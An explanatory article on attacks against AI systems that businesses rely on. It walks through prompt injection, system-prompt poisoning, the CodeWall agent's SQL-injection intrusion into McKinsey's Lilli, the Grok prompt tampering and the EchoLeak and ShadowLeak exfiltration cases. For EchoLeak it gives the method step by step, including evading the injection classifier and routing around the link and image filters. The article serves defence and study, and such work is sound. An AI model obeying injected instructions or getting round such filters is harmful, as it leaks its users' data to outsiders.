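# Cognitive infrastructure attacks: how the AI systems that businesses rely on are attacked

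## What a cognitive infrastructure attack is and where an AI system can be attacked

A cognitive infrastructure attack is an attempt to corrupt, steal or disable an AI system that an organisation relies on to advise, decide or act. The system might be a chatbot that answers employees' questions, a classifier that screens loan applications, or an agent, which is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks such as placing orders. Some of these attacks are ordinary break-ins to the servers that run the AI. But a supplier who hides a sentence in a brochure that a company's AI reads, or a stranger whose web pages end up in the model's training data, may be able to change what the AI recommends without getting past the company's passwords or firewalls.

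"Cognitive infrastructure attack" is a new label that few specialists use. Researchers usually say "adversarial machine learning", which *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Practitioners more often say "AI security", which *Securing AI Systems* (2025) defines as protecting AI systems from malicious acts against their confidentiality, integrity or availability. These terms correspond only loosely to "cognitive infrastructure attack". For instance, Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform underneath a model to traditional cybersecurity, but the broader term includes them because a company that acts on corrupted advice suffers the same harm however the attacker corrupted it.

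Terminology is least settled for the newest systems, AI agents. In *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, Radanliev, Santos and Maple describe the terms used in agent research as fragmented. They searched a large index of academic papers and found 973 records on adversarial attacks on AI and 101 on attacks on agents.

*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts US Census Bureau data from October 2026. On a six-survey average, 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees reported using AI in some business function within the previous two weeks. A US Chamber of Commerce finding comes closer to measuring reliance, rather than just use. Among small firms that use AI, 75% said that losing some of their access to it would hurt their bottom line, according to *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (Texas Border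 Business, 2026). That figure is rough because it reflects owners' expectations and was gathered by a business lobby.

### Where the phrase comes from

"Cognitive" attacks were originally attacks on people. Thompson and Guillory's *The history of the semantic hacking project* traces the idea to a 1994 scheme by the defence analyst Martin Libicki. He sorted attacks on computer networks into physical attacks on hardware, syntactic attacks on a system's functioning (viruses, for example) and semantic attacks, which leave the system running but manipulate decisions based on it. Libicki already allowed that the decision-maker might be a software agent. The Semantic Hacking Project, which ran at Dartmouth College from 2001 to 2003, adopted the semantic category, renamed it "cognitive attacks" and emphasised human interpretation.

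One of the project's cases shows that such an attack needs little technology. In 1999 three people bought shares in NEI Webworld, a defunct company, for between 5 and 17 cents each. They then posted more than 500 messages about an imaginary buyout on internet boards, drove the price to $15 within a day and made $364,000, all without hacking anything. If trading software had been reading those boards instead of human investors, the same messages would have been an attack on an automated decision.

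The phrase "an attack on cognitive infrastructure" appeared in 2018 in Just Security's *Information Operations are a Cybersecurity Problem*, where Jonathan Morgan and Renée DiResta used it to describe information warfare. They meant the infrastructure of people, society and systems of belief, and they wanted governments and social media companies to fight disinformation with the methods of network defence. Many writers still use the phrase in that sense. *Cognitive Warfare* (2026) adopts a definition of cognitive attacks as operations that target human minds.

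The vocabulary gradually came to include machines. *Hacking Things That Think*, a 2024 talk at BSides Las Vegas, presented a catalogue of more than 350 "cognitive" weaknesses and techniques that covered both humans and AI. In 2025, *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* proposed the name "cognitive cybersecurity" for defending the way AI systems reason. In March 2026, the computer scientist Niusha Shafiabady called AI itself cognitive infrastructure in *As AI becomes cognitive infrastructure, policy-makers must govern for resilience*, an article on the World Economic Forum's website, which marks the views as hers alone. She was writing about her worry that people who hand their reasoning to AI will get worse at it, not about attacks on the AI.

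A business version of the idea is closer to the present meaning. S&P Global's *How does the enterprise control reality when AI becomes infrastructure?* (2026) describes AI as a shared layer that carries context and judgement across a company's workflows. Previously, a misreading in one tool tended to stay there because people reconciled conflicting reports in meetings. An error in a shared layer can reach many workflows before anyone checks them against each other. S&P Global was concerned with confusion and drift, but the same reach would make the layer worth attacking.

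### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and plain mistakes

News coverage often fails to distinguish attacks that use AI from attacks on AI systems. When a criminal has a chatbot write phishing emails, the victim may own no AI. An attack on an AI system could involve altering the chatbot a bank uses to advise its customers. *OllamaDrama* (2026), a study of attacks on exposed AI servers, distinguishes both kinds of attack from the use of AI for defence.

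The distinction matters most when someone quotes a total. National Law Review's *Critical Infrastructure at Risk* (2026) cites 22,000 complaints to the FBI in 2025 that had some connection to AI, with losses of nearly $900 million. It also cites a largely automated hacking campaign that the AI developer Anthropic reported. The article offers both as examples of attackers using AI, and neither shows how often someone corrupts a company's own AI.

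Unintentional errors also fall outside the subject. Language models sometimes produce false statements on their own, and Vassilev and colleagues exclude flaws that cause failures without an adversary. Intent separates an attack from an error, but a company sees only the output, and a bad recommendation looks the same whether the model made an error or a competitor tampered with its sources. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs to know exactly what text the model received before it made the recommendation.

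### How a business AI system produces an answer

A fictional company that makes water pumps uses an AI procurement assistant to compare suppliers on price, quality, delivery record and financial health, rank them, and draft purchase orders. Like many firms, it rents the underlying model from a provider and combines it with its own software and documents. The whole arrangement is an AI decision system, meaning a model together with the instructions, data, memory, tools and services it uses to advise, decide or act. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a paper from Sandia National Laboratories, also treats the model as one component of a larger system.

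Long before the pump company signs a contract, the provider gathers a vast amount of text, much of it from the public internet, and trains the model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the predictions are good. The provider then trains the model further on examples of well-written answers and on people's ratings of its replies, so that it behaves like an assistant. The weights normally stay fixed while customers use the model, so what a buyer types doesn't change them.

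Suppose a buyer asks a company's AI assistant which of five bidders should supply valves for a new pump. The company's software adds other text to the question before passing it to the model. It starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user speaks to it. Here, the operator has told the assistant to require a current safety certificate, weigh late deliveries heavily and never reveal one bidder's price to another. In the next step, retrieval, the software searches the company's files for bids, certificates and audit reports, and copies the passages most relevant to the question into the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software may also add notes from the assistant's memory, such as this buyer's preference for suppliers within a day's drive.

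The bundle then passes through an AI gateway, software that routes a company's requests to one or more model providers and usually holds the access keys. The provider's servers run the model and send back an answer, one token at a time. Sometimes the answer is a request to use a tool, such as a credit-rating service or the purchasing system. The company's software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything through the model again. An agent is essentially this loop repeated until the task is done.

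### One stream of text

By the time the valve question reaches the model, the company's rules, the suppliers' brochures and the buyer's words are a single sequence of tokens. Developers add tags that label each part by source, such as system, user or tool output. They train models to give the system prompt more authority than the user, and to treat tool output as information, never as a command. But the tags are part of the same sequence as the text they label. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

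*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says that a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and that there is no such thing as data or an instruction inside it. A sentence in a brochure influences that prediction in the same way as a sentence in the system prompt.

The tags could still work if models tracked them reliably. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether they do. The researchers wrapped identical passages in different role tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Since the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. But when a text imitated another role, the classifiers assigned it to that role, whatever its tag. The degree of confusion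 also predicted how often attacks succeeded. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. These classifiers need access to a model's internals, so the direct evidence comes from models whose weights are public.

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by placing instructions in content that a model will read, such as a document or web page, so that the model follows them as if its user or operator had given them. In David C's example, a recruitment tool scores CVs, and a candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. A supplier with no login to the pump company's assistant can do the same in a bid, using white text on the white background of a PDF to ask any AI that processes the file for a favourable ranking. A buyer who opens the PDF sees an ordinary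 bid, but the retrieval software extracts text of any colour and adds the hidden line to the model's input, alongside the company's own rules.

Vassilev and colleagues liken the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. David C thinks the comparison gives people false confidence. A database engine handles commands and data differently, and developers can use a standard technique, the parameterised query, to guarantee that a visitor's text never runs as a command. Language models have no equivalent guarantee, and he doubts that they ever will. He prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with real authority that an outsider can trick into misusing it. On that view, the danger depends largely on what the assistant can do, so a hidden line that reaches an assistant with the power to issue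 orders is considerably worse than one that sways a ranking.

Developers train models to resist attacks, and benchmark scores have become very good. Ye and colleagues are sceptical of these scores because, in earlier tests, human attackers who could adapt their wording succeeded almost every time against models with near-perfect results. They conclude that current models mostly recognise familiar attacks without keeping track of who is speaking. If so, a high score is much weaker evidence that a model will resist new attacks than that it will resist familiar ones.

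### What an attacker can damage

Security specialists have long sorted harm by three properties: confidentiality (data stays secret), integrity (it stays correct) and availability (it stays usable). These apply to AI without much difficulty, although some researchers want to add to them. The procurement assistant loses confidentiality if a planted instruction leads it to copy one bidder's price into an email to another. It loses integrity if someone edits its ranking rules so that a supplier with no safety certificate comes first. It loses availability if an attacker floods it with slow-to-process requests, so that buyers cannot use it on the day a tender closes.

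One technique can serve more than one of these aims. Vassilev and colleagues list indirect prompt injection under all three, though they call confidentiality "privacy". For generative AI they add a fourth aim, misuse, where someone gets around the owner's restrictions on the system, for example to obtain dangerous instructions. Misuse may harm third parties without compromising the owner's data or decisions.

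According to Smith and Ingram, intruders' aims are shifting as companies adopt AI. Attackers traditionally broke into a network to gain higher privileges, move from machine to machine and steal data. If the network includes an AI system, an intruder can instead skew its outputs, slow it down, or trigger so many false alarms that its operators stop trusting it.

### Who can write to each part

Whether an attack is feasible depends on who can put something into the system and where. For the pump company's assistant, the answers are roughly as follows.

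| Part | Who can write to it | What an attacker could change | What the company would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Anyone whose web pages or files the provider collects | What the model associates with a supplier's name (data poisoning), or a backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present | Probably nothing, since the model behaves normally in ordinary tests |
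| Weights | The provider's engineers, or an intruder with their access | The model itself, by swapping in an altered copy | A mismatch between file fingerprints, if the provider checks them |
| System prompt | The company's developers and administrators | The ranking rules, such as the certificate requirement | Fluent answers that apply the wrong rule; an edit in the change log, if one exists |
| Retrieved documents | Staff who upload files; suppliers who send bids | Facts about a bidder, or hidden instructions | An odd ranking, if a buyer goes back to the files |
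| Memory | The assistant's software, which saves notes from chats and documents | Lasting preferences or false facts (memory poisoning) | The same supplier turning up in unrelated conversations |
| User input | Employees; suppliers, through an online bid form | A single judgement, for example by altering the scan of a forged certificate until the model accepts it (evasion) | One wrong verdict among many right ones |
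| Tools | The firms that run them, and whoever supplies their data | The credit rating that the assistant receives | A rating that disagrees with another source |
| AI gateway | The company's IT staff; the gateway's developers | Where requests go, who can read them and who holds the keys | A strange bill, or requests to an unfamiliar address |
| Provider | The provider's staff and its own suppliers | The model's version, its settings or its uptime | An outage at once; a subtle change perhaps never |

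In model extraction, an attacker steals a model by querying it and using its answers to recover its parameters or train an imitation. This requires no write access, so anyone with an account can try. The original keeps working throughout, and the owner's best clue is an unusual pattern of queries.

Outsiders can reach more of the system than its owners might expect. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers partly by what they control: the training data, the model, the documents the model reads while running, or only the ability to ask it questions. A valve supplier controls some of those documents when it submits a bid. The company built the assistant to read what suppliers send, so it cannot remove that access without defeating the assistant's purpose.

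The system prompt and the gateway are different because an outsider normally has to break in to change them. Smith and Ingram argue that once an attacker has such access, tampering with the software around a model is often easier than the mathematical attacks common in the academic literature. An intruder may only need to edit a text file of ranking rules, whereas the mathematical attacks often assume detailed knowledge of the model, and some fail outside the laboratory.

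Attacks on integrity are the hardest to detect. Everyone in the purchasing department notices an outage, but to notice a corrupted ranking, a buyer would have to know the right one already, and the company introduced the assistant so that buyers would not have to work it out. David C advises deciding in advance what normal behaviour looks like and logging enough to spot departures from it, potentially including the model's full input and output and every use of a tool. Attackers usually need several attempts to get the wording right, so a run of failed tool calls may reveal them before an attempt succeeds.

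## McKinsey's Lilli: write access to an AI assistant's standing instructions

On 28 February 2026 an AI agent belonging to CodeWall, a security start-up, broke into the database behind Lilli, the in-house AI assistant of the consulting firm McKinsey. CodeWall reported that the database held Lilli's standing instructions and that the agent could have rewritten them. The agent did not change any of them, so the case shows how exposed such instructions can be but is not evidence that anyone has corrupted a consultancy's advice this way.

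McKinsey's staff use Lilli heavily. The firm rolled it out in July 2023 and says that 72% of the firm is active on it, that it receives more than 500,000 prompts a month, and that it saves up to 30% of the time spent searching for and synthesising knowledge. Lilli also drafts slides, and Entrepreneur's *McKinsey Is Using AI to Create PowerPoints* cites a senior partner who says the average user turns to it 17 times a week. These figures all come from McKinsey, which has a reason to present them favourably. FStech's *McKinsey working to fix flaws in AI system after hack* points out that the firm cites Lilli as evidence of its expertise when it sells advice on AI.

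Lilli works much like the pump company's procurement assistant. Jacky Wright, then McKinsey's chief technology and platform officer, described the process to The Stack in early 2025. Lilli searches the firm's documents by meaning and by keyword, re-ranks the passages it finds, filters out irrelevant ones and has a language model write an answer with citations. The citations help a consultant check the answer's facts more than its judgements, such as which of two risks it puts first.

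### How the agent got in

CodeWall sells automated security testing. Its founder, Paul Price, is its only employee, according to the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*. Price told The Stack that he asked a model to suggest prominent organisations with public guidelines for reporting security flaws, and that it picked McKinsey. By his account, the break-in took two hours and $20 of tokens.

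The fullest description of the attack is CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*. The agent started with a domain name and no login. It found that anyone could read the documentation for Lilli's API, the interface that other programs use to send Lilli requests. The documentation listed more than 200 endpoints, addresses that each accept a particular kind of request. Most required a login, but 22 did not, and one of those saved users' searches to Lilli's database.

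That endpoint was open to SQL injection. Most business software sends commands to its database in a language called SQL. A programmer writes the fixed part of a command, such as one that saves a search under a user's name, and leaves gaps for the user's text. If the software pastes that text straight into a gap, an attacker can type something that the database treats as the end of the gap and the start of a new command.

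Lilli's developers used the standard defence, parameterised queries, which send values separately from the command, but they applied it to only part of each request. Requests arrived as JSON, a format that pairs field names with values, such as a field called "query" with the value "steel tariffs". The software protected the values but pasted the field names into the command. D'Angelo's *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* cites guidance from the security organisation OWASP to explain that parameterised queries cannot fix this, because the names of tables and columns are part of the command itself. Programmers have to check each name against a fixed list of permitted names instead. Many testing tools focus on values, which may be why a widely used scanner missed the flaw when CodeWall ran it on Lilli.

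The agent found the gap when its field names appeared word for word in database error messages. CodeWall calls the next 15 attempts "blind" because the agent could not see the command it was trying to break into and had to infer its structure from the errors. After those attempts, live data began to arrive. The agent combined the injection with a second flaw. Lilli did not check whether the person requesting a record was allowed to see it, so the agent could read individual employees' search histories. Within two hours of starting, according to CodeWall, the agent could read and write the entire production database.

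CodeWall emailed McKinsey's security team on 1 March. By the end of the next day, McKinsey had closed the unauthenticated endpoints, taken its development environment offline and blocked access to the public documentation. CodeWall published its account on 9 March. Price says McKinsey's team read and amended the text before publication.

### What CodeWall reached and what it took

CodeWall's figures are very large, but it is often unclear what they count.

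| Material | CodeWall's figure | What the figure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chat messages in plain text | 46.5 million | How many the agent actually read |
| Files | 728,000 | Whether the agent could open them or only list their names |
| User accounts | 57,000 | Whose they are, since CodeWall puts the staff at just over 43,000 |
| Prompt and model configurations | 95, across 12 types of model | How many contain a system prompt, and how many consultants each one serves |
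| Document chunks used for retrieval | 3.68 million | Whether the agent copied any |

McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirmed the vulnerability. It said an investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, had found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party accessed client data or confidential client information. A person close to the firm told the Financial Times that the files themselves were stored separately and were "never at risk". CodeWall, by contrast, says the list of files included direct download addresses.

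The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because CodeWall mostly describes what its agent could reach, while McKinsey's statement is about what the agent opened. Edward Kiledjian, in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform*, complains that CodeWall doesn't distinguish between what its agent could reach, what it opened and what it took. He finds the attack plausible, but notes that CodeWall published no screenshots, file fingerprints or other proof, and doubts that the details given are enough to establish full read and write access within two hours. McKinsey's confirmation establishes that there was a serious flaw, but not the row counts or whether the agent's write access extended to the prompts.

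Later retellings dropped most of these qualifications. Milliman, an actuarial firm, describes the agent as "pulling out" all 46.5 million messages along with the "credentials" of 57,000 users. CodeWall claimed only that the messages were accessible, and it mentioned accounts, not passwords. Several retellings also describe the 95 configurations as 95 writable system prompts.

CodeWall also had a commercial interest in publicizing the hack. Its post ends with an invitation to potential customers, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* says the hack also served to advertise the company. Within five weeks, CodeWall published similar posts about McKinsey's main rivals, Boston Consulting Group and Bain, both ending with the same pitch. *How We Hacked BCG's Data Warehouse* reports that an endpoint without a login accepted database commands and had full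 write privileges over data that feeds the firm's advice. *How We Hacked Bain's Competitive Intelligence Platform* reports a password in a public file, another SQL injection and a system prompt of 18,621 characters that any logged-in user could read. CodeWall doesn't claim that it could have changed that prompt. The two later posts make it less likely that McKinsey was unusually careless, although all three accounts come from the same seller.

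Critics also disagree about whether CodeWall had permission. Price told The Stack that he considered McKinsey's disclosure policy explicit authorisation to test. Kiledjian replies that such a policy is not blanket permission to explore a production database, and that nobody has confirmed that the policy covered Lilli. The volunteer-run AI Incident Database lists the case as an incident (*Incident 1412*) rather than a theoretical weakness because CodeWall reported unauthorised access to a live system.

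D'Angelo, a co-founder of the AI-testing company Promptfoo, considers this an ordinary software failure that happened to reach an AI system. But he thinks the AI changed the consequences, because someone who can write to such a database can change how the assistant behaves.

### One edit, every answer

Altering the system prompt would affect the advice consultants receive from then on, while stealing chat logs reveals what they have already discussed. If the application reads the current prompt from a database, an edit takes effect with the next question. A new version of the software would normally go through review and testing before it reached tens of thousands of staff, but a database row can be changed without either, and a single SQL command can change every row in a table.

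According to CodeWall, an attacker who changed Lilli's prompts could have skewed financial models or risk assessments, removed the rules on what Lilli must refuse, or made it slip confidential details into text that consultants would paste into documents for clients. The last of these would turn an attack on integrity into a breach of confidentiality, because the consultants themselves would send the data out. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) argues that consultants would have kept trusting Lilli, unaware that anything had changed.

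Editing the system prompt also avoids the main difficulty of indirect prompt injection, which is that the model has been trained to put the operator's instructions ahead of text hidden in, for example, a supplier's bid. The same training makes the model more likely to follow an intruder's changes to the system prompt, because it treats them as the operator's instructions.

Guo and Cai (2025), in *System Prompt Poisoning*, tested how far models follow corrupted instructions. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, altered system prompts and ordinary tasks such as scoring emails for spam and checking code for security flaws. Blunt instructions worked on every model and task. For example, a model told that the code contained no vulnerabilities missed flaws it had previously found.

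A subtler attack used worked examples with correct answers but faulty reasoning. The examples compared decimals by treating the digits after the point as whole numbers, which gives the right result for 9.7 and 9.8 but wrongly makes 7.18 larger than 7.8. A reviewer who checked only the answers would have found nothing wrong. The attack generally worked on conventional models. It worked less reliably on reasoning models, and the larger ones sometimes noticed the contradiction. Asking the model to think step by step did not protect users. On the arithmetic task, they had to spell out the correct steps themselves, which few people would do when asking an assistant a question.

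The models in the study are now old, and Guo and Cai graded their results only as highly effective, partly effective or not effective. Newer models may well be better at spotting bad reasoning. Blunt instructions are harder to defend against, because a model has no obvious way to tell a malicious ranking rule from a legitimate one that looks odd.

### Prompts that people did change

Unauthorised prompt changes have happened, though insiders made the best-known ones. In February 2025 an employee of xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, added a line to Grok's prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that the employee thought the change would help and had not asked anyone to confirm it. X users spotted the line because xAI had made Grok's prompts public, and the company reversed the change.

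Three months later, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and said someone had circumvented its review process, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The answers stopped within hours. According to Cheddar, the company then promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent staff from changing them without review and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

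Both changes were discovered quickly, partly because the public could read the prompt in the first case and the answers about South Africa were absurd in the second. Lilli's prompts were internal, and an attacker who wanted to influence a consultancy's advice would be unlikely to make the change so obvious.

In a case from November 2026, researchers at the security company Check Point examined Haiou, a bundle of files people install to remove the restrictions on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Drimel's *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (2026) reports that Haiou also rewrites the agent's trusted instructions so that it advertises an AI gateway. An ordinary greeting triggers the advertisement, according to El Comercio's *‘Prompt Adware’, la nueva amenaza de seguridad empresarial*. The researchers saw no theft of company data. When they tried the same instructions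 on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it identified them as an injection attempt and refused. A model can therefore sometimes reject tampered instructions, at least when they look like an attack, but an extra sentence about how to weigh suppliers would look much more like something the operator wrote.

### Would a changed prompt leave a trace?

CodeWall claims that a modified prompt, unlike a compromised server, "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian calls this too absolute, because whether the edit leaves a trail depends on what the target records. Some common security tools would miss it, though. They watch for altered files or unfamiliar programs, and the edit changes only a row of data, which the application does routinely.

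A database with audit logging can record the time of every write and the account responsible. In an SQL injection that account is the application's own, so the entry would not identify the intruder, but an investigator could match its time against the web server's record of incoming requests. The agent's failed attempts probably also left a series of database errors. McKinsey's forensic review presumably relied on some records, although neither company has said what Lilli logged. The May change to Grok's prompt also left a trace, since xAI could date it to about 3:15 in the morning.

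Logs are useful only if they survive the intrusion and somebody reads them. An intruder who can write to the whole database may be able to delete a log stored there, and CodeWall says Bain's platform kept its activity log in the database. McKinsey said in its statement that a researcher alerted it to the vulnerability, and it did not mention any alarm of its own.

McKinsey's statement addresses the confidentiality of client data. It also leaves open whether anyone had changed a prompt before CodeWall arrived. Lilli had been running for more than two years, and closing the endpoints would not have undone an earlier edit. There is no sign of such an edit, but to rule one out, McKinsey would have had to compare the live prompts with a trusted copy.

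Version control provides that copy. Developers already use it to record who changed each line of code and when, and to restore earlier versions. It works equally well for prompts, although *Prompting in the Wild* (2024), a study of prompt changes in open-source software, found gaps in how developers documented their changes. An investigator who finds a strange line in the history may therefore not know whether a colleague meant to add it. An edit made directly in the live database would not appear in the history, so the company has to keep comparing the live prompts with the saved copy.

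Software can do this with a hash function, which turns a text into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does. The company stores the fingerprint of each approved prompt and compares it with the live prompt's fingerprint, ideally before every request. It must store the approved fingerprints where the application cannot change them, or an intruder could replace them along with the prompts.

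A digital signature is stronger. The company signs each approved prompt with a secret key, and the software that calls the model rejects any prompt without a valid signature. Without the key, an intruder who controlled the database could not get new wording accepted, though they could still delete a prompt or restore an old signed one.

Few established standards cover this. *Prompt Fencing* (2025) notes that existing signing schemes protect the model but not the prompts it receives while running. *A2AS* (2025) proposes attaching a hash to each prompt, so that the system can reject a corrupted one and log the full request for investigators. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, also link the records of a model's inputs in a chain, so that altering one record breaks the chain. They report catching every attack in a representative set, with no false alarms. That is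 encouraging, but Rajagopalan works for a security company, and real intruders would adapt to the defence. Stopping the edit that CodeWall described would take much less, because ordinary signing tools can already sign a text file.

Signatures do not help against someone who has the authority to sign. In May 2025, the person who changed Grok's prompt got around xAI's existing review process. Requiring a second person's signature would make such changes harder if the software enforces the rule and staff cannot switch it off.

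Users who cannot see an AI system's prompt have to look for changes in its answers. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes asking a model the same questions at intervals and testing statistically whether the pattern of replies has shifted. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) counts three Grok incidents in 2025 that involved modified system prompts. Its method uses questions on which a model is almost evenly split between two replies, because a small change can alter which one it gives. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that can detect a single step of extra training from the probabilities a model gives for one token. These methods show that something has changed, but not what or why, and the last two were developed mainly on altered models rather than altered prompts. McKinsey can read its own prompts,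 so comparing their text is simpler.

A company can quickly restore an assistant's instructions once it knows they have changed, but finding the bad advice takes longer. Wharton recommends asking after any breach whether the model's behaviour changed and whether its past outputs need rechecking. At more than 500,000 prompts a month, rechecking is practical only if the company has recorded which version of the instructions the model used for each answer.

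## EchoLeak: an email that made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak company data

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a stranger influence the AI assistant by sending an email, without having to break into a database as CodeWall's agent did to reach Lilli's instructions. If Copilot retrieved the email while answering an employee's question, it could pass confidential company data to the sender, even if the employee never opened the email or clicked on anything. The security company Aim Security disclosed the flaw on 11 June 2025. Its researchers showed that the attack worked, but nobody has reported a victim.

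The researchers told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public documents. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

### What Copilot can read

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside programs such as Outlook, Word and Teams. When an employee asks it a question, it can search her mailbox, her stored files, the company's internal SharePoint sites and her Teams chats, and give the model whatever looks relevant. Microsoft says Copilot uses only data that the employee already has permission to view, as People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* reports. Old sharing settings, public links and overly broad group permissions can give employees access to more than the company intended.

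The mailbox differs from the other sources because anyone can add to it. Outsiders cannot log in to Copilot and ask it questions, but their emails can still turn up in its searches. An employee who asks about parental leave might get an answer based partly on the company's leave policy and partly on a stranger's email that claims to explain it.

### From an email to a leak

Ravia (2025), the head of the research team, gives the fullest account of the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The email first had to get past a classifier, a program that Microsoft had trained to recognise prompt injections and stop them before they reached the model. An email that told Copilot to ignore its rules would probably have failed, so the researchers addressed their instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned Copilot or AI. The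 classifier did not catch the email because ordinary business emails are also full of instructions to their readers. Ravia adds that better classifiers are hard to train because good collections of real injections are scarce.

Next, Copilot had to retrieve the email. Software that searches by meaning typically turns each passage into a list of numbers, like a position on a map, and fetches the passages closest to the question. A short email has one position, so only a narrow range of questions will bring it up. The researchers wrote a long email with sections disguised as guides to onboarding, leave and other staff matters, and repeated their instructions in each. If the software split the email into pieces, questions on different subjects could each match one. Ravia did not know exactly how Copilot's search worked, but in the team's tests the email came up for various topics. Nothing at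 this stage separated outside text from the company's internal documents.

The model now had part of the email in its input, next to the internal material it was using to answer the question. The email asked its reader to pick out the most sensitive information there and put it into a web address. The model followed these instructions when it should have treated the email as information. Microsoft's permission checks did not prevent this, because the employee was entitled to read the material. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text from outside directs a model to trusted data that the sender could not reach. It is a good example of David C's "confusable deputy", since the sender used Copilot's access to the files.

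The attack still had to get the data out of the company. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation for formatting such as links and images. Microsoft's software removed links to outside websites before the employee saw them, but it caught only links written in the usual way, with the address straight after the link's text. Markdown also allows the address to be given separately, like a footnote. The researchers used this second form to get a working link onto the employee's screen, and clicking it would have sent them the data.

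They then replaced the link with an image, which needs no click because a browser loads images automatically. To load one, the browser sends a request to the image's address, and whoever runs the server there can read any data that Copilot has put in the address. Copilot's content security policy, a list of the websites from which the page may load images, would have blocked a request to the researchers' server. But the list included many Microsoft services, and one in Teams would fetch another web address on request. The browser sent the data to Teams in a permitted request, and Teams passed it on to the researchers.

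Copilot normally cites its sources, which might have led the employee to the strange email. The researchers avoided this by writing in the email that, for compliance reasons, the "recipient" should never refer to it. Reddy and Gujral think the employee would have seen nothing more suspicious than a broken link or image.

The sender could obtain anything in the model's input for that conversation, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had fetched. This would not include the whole mailbox, but the sender could wait for many conversations to collect more data.

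Ravia calls EchoLeak the first zero-click attack on a major AI application to cause concrete security damage. He says earlier demonstrations either required the user to point the assistant at the malicious content or could extract only limited data. Others found it less novel. Zenity Labs notes in *EchoLeak* that this route into Copilot had been public for almost a year. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’*, describes the attack as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

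### Why the flaw has two severity scores

Microsoft gave EchoLeak, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, shows the ratings behind each score. In both sets of ratings, the attack works over a network, is not complex, requires no login or user action, and can severely damage confidentiality.

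Microsoft's score and the US database's score differ because of two ratings. The first is scope, which records whether a flaw in one component lets an attacker harm something that a different component is responsible for protecting. Microsoft's rating was yes, and the database's was no. The second is integrity, where Microsoft's rating was a small loss and the database's was none. Changing only the scope would raise the database's score from 7.5 to 8.6, changing only the integrity rating would raise it to 8.2, and changing both gives 9.3.

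Microsoft's ratings seem to fit the attack better. A flaw in Copilot exposed files that other parts of Microsoft 365 were meant to protect, and the email changed the answer the employee saw.

Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the flaw in its assessment of 14 June 2025. Microsoft could probably check this more easily than its customers could, because any stolen data would have passed through its Teams service.

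### ShadowLeak and leaks from the provider's servers

In EchoLeak, the employee's browser sent out the data, so a company that logged its staff's web traffic might have had a record of the request. However, the destination would have looked like an ordinary Teams address.

In September 2025, the security company Radware disclosed ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which searches the web and a user's connected accounts to write reports. Instructions hidden in an email told the agent to collect personal details from the user's Gmail inbox and add them to a web address. The agent then opened the address from OpenAI's servers, so the request never passed through the company's firewall or appeared in its traffic logs. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Radware published its findings.

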